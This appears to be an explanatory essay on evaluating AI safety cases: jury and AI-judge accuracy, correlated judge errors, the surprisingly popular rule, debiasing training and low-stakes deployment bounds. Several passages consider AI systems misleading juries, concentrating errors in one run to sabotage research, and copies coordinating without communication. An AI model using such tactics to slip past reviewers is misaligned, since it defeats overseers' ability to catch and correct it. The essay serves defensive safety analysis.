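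After a debate, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Weighting votes by confidence would be riskier after a conversation with a single adviser, because those conversations raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate.

Letting people discuss the debate in groups of two to four before giving a final answer made no clear difference to their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

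### AI panels that share their errors

Adding AI judges is much cheaper than adding people, but it helps only if the AI judges make different mistakes from one another. Carro and colleagues also built panels from three or seven copies of one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, and instructed each copy to start with a correct or a mistaken belief. When most copies held the mistaken belief, voting did not correct the error, and enlarging the panel from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

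Discussion between copies of the same model tended to favour the majority, and more so when the majority was wrong. In panels of three, outnumbered judges who started out right gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those who started out wrong adopted it 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models, and discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave these judges different personas, so we don't know which kind of variety helped.

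The researchers planted the mistaken beliefs in these experiments, so the results show how a shared error affects a panel, but not how often panels share one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured shared errors among AI judges without planting beliefs. In one test, the errors of judges built from a single Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. For MiniMax models, the correlation was about 0.66 to 0.71.

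A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.05 independent judges, and nine with a correlation of 0.68 about 1.4.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that panels of models from different companies also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 questions that one AI judge had got wrong with high confidence. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong on some of these questions, but a company that took agreement between the four models as strong evidence would often have been misled.

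People and AI models make partly different mistakes, so a panel of both might judge better than either alone, but the evidence for this is weak. When participants in Carro and colleagues' study discussed a debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The debaters in that study also were not trained against the jury. A system trained to win a jury's approval could learn which claims mislead most of its members, and a jury gives no protection against weaknesses its members share.

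### The answer that is more popular than expected

A majority can be wrong while a few people know better. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) suggests a way to find those people's answer without knowing who they are. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

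Take the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes and predict that 80% of people will agree with them. The other 35% know the right answer but realise that many people don't, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is then

0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% = 76.5%.

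Only 65% actually said yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule picks it. The rule works here because the people who know the answer also know about the common mistake, while those who make the mistake are unaware of it.

The researchers tested the rule on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, on dermatologists' diagnoses and on estimates of art prices. According to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. The rule doesn't require a record of how each person did on earlier questions, so Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for one-off decisions, such as a panel's verdict on the scientific merit of a proposal. That makes it attractive for safety reviews, where such records hardly exist.

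The rule fails if nobody has the relevant knowledge. Suppose a shared bias leads 80% of reviewers to approve a flawed safety plan, and the other 20% reject it for unrelated reasons. If everyone predicts about 80% approval, neither verdict is surprisingly popular, so the rule can't identify the correct one. An undocumented bias that affects a whole field could easily produce this result, as could an AI system whose arguments convince everyone.

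The rule can also pick a mistaken minority's answer. Suppose 95% of reviewers rightly accept a measurement and predict that 97% will accept it. The other 5% wrongly reject it, know that their view is unusual and predict that 90% will accept it. On average, reviewers predict that 3.35% will reject the measurement, but 5% do, so the rule picks rejection. A company using the rule would need to test it on questions that resemble its own and have known answers.

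### Training judges to resist known biases

Companies could also try to make the judges less biased. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested whether a single training session could reduce six biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias. Some participants watched an instructional video, and others played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback.

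| Training | Reduction in bias straight afterwards | Reduction at least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | at least 32% | at least 24% |
| Video | at least 19% | at least 19% |

These are large effects for one session, and they also appeared on kinds of problems the training had not covered. But much of the bias remained. A 24% reduction would cut an eight-point shift in judges' verdicts to about six points.

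Sellier and colleagues (2019) gave a game of this kind to 290 business students and tested its effect outside the laboratory. The students analysed a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. They did not know that the case was a test of bias, and the course schedule determined whether they played the game before or after it. Students who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, the one that fitted the hypothesis the case had suggested. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* cautions that this is a single field experiment and that other researchers need to repeat it.

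The games warn players about a bias, teach them which way it skews judgment, and give them feedback and coaching. Designers can only write such a game for a bias that someone has already described. The benefits carried over to new problems, but the training targeted the same biases throughout, so the results are little evidence of whether it helps with biases it did not mention. A habit of looking for evidence against one's own view might help with some of those.

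A checklist has the same limit. Both are still worth using, because known biases do harm too.

### Keeping each mistake small

Another approach is to try to limit the damage from errors that judges miss. Buhl and colleagues rely on this in their safety case sketch. They confine their research agent to low-stakes work, where a few bad decisions can do only a little harm.

Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost and *k* the number of decisions the agent makes before the company retrains it. The setting is low-stakes if ρ*k* is small compared with everything at risk. Over *T* decisions, Buhl and colleagues suggest, the total loss should then grow no faster than

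ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*,

where ε′ is the rate of errors that remain after training.

The expression ρ*k*√*T* covers errors that retraining corrects. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average cost of these errors falls over time. The expression ρε′*T* covers errors that training leaves in place, including those the judges can't see, such as errors caused by an undocumented bias. Their average cost never falls. If a decision can cost at most £1,000 and 0.1% of decisions contain such an error, the average cost is up to £1 per decision, however often the company retrains. Even without finding the bias, the company can reduce the damage by giving the agent lower-stakes decisions.

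In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a document like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Before anyone uses the paper, a separately trained copy of the system checks it in several debates, and the company rejects the paper unless it passes every debate.

Repeated checks help much less if the judges share a bias. Suppose a flawed paper has a 10% chance of passing one debate. If the debates fail independently, it has a 0.1% chance of passing three. If instead 10% of flawed papers appeal to a bias all the judges share, those papers will pass every time, and the chance stays at 10% however many debates the company holds.

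### What if the errors come together?

Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if it did the worst possible damage, so the agent is safe only if it can't make enough errors in one run to carry out sabotage.

Even if we assume the worst about each error, the risk also depends on how errors are spread across runs. Suppose sabotage would take 25 bad actions in one run, and the agent makes an average of ten errors per run of 10,000 actions. If the errors occur independently, the chance of 25 or more in one run is only about one in 20,000. But if 99 runs contain no errors and the hundredth contains 1,000, the average is still ten, and sabotage is possible in the hundredth run. This could happen if one kind of task triggered a bias that the others did not.

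In its research agenda, UK AISI raises the related concern that a sufficiently advanced system might choose where the remaining failures occur, whereas standard learning theory treats them as random. A safety case therefore needs either a limit on the errors in each run or good reason to think the system can't concentrate them.

Buhl and colleagues also describe ways harm might build up across runs. The agent might write misleading papers that contain nothing false. Copies of the same system might follow the same plan without communicating. A developer also needs people to judge how many bad actions sabotage would take, and a bias can affect that judgement. If they think 25 are necessary when five would do, the calculation will underestimate the risk.

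A mistake that does no harm inside the data centre can also matter later. If a biased reviewer accepts a paper that wrongly concludes that a test detects scheming, the company may use that test to approve a much more dangerous system. Buhl and colleagues expect the low-stakes claim to fail for the most dangerous systems. They hope that earlier systems, under careful restrictions, could do safety research that helps with later ones, but someone would still have to recognise which of that research was right.

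### Arguments that do not depend on the same judges

Buhl and colleagues suggest combining debate training with other evidence of safety, such as studies of a model's internals or tests that give it what looks like a chance to misbehave unobserved. Several flawed arguments can together make a decent case if they are independent.

Suppose a company has three arguments that its system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the reviewers share a bias that makes all three wrong at once. To keep each argument's overall chance of being wrong at 20%, each must have an 11.1% chance of failing for reasons of its own when the bias is absent. The chance that all three are wrong is then

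0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 10.1%,

more than 12 times as high as before. A fourth argument that the same bias could undermine would barely reduce it.

The company would gain more from an argument that relies on different people or on no verdict. It could hire outside specialists to try to break out of the data centre and record whether they succeed, or have a computer check a mathematical proof about the debate protocol. People would still have to decide whether the specialists' attempts resembled what the AI system might try, and whether the proof's assumptions held for the real debaters and judges. If the same reviewers made all these decisions, a bias they shared could affect every argument, so the company should assign the decisions to separate groups with different training and stakes in the release.
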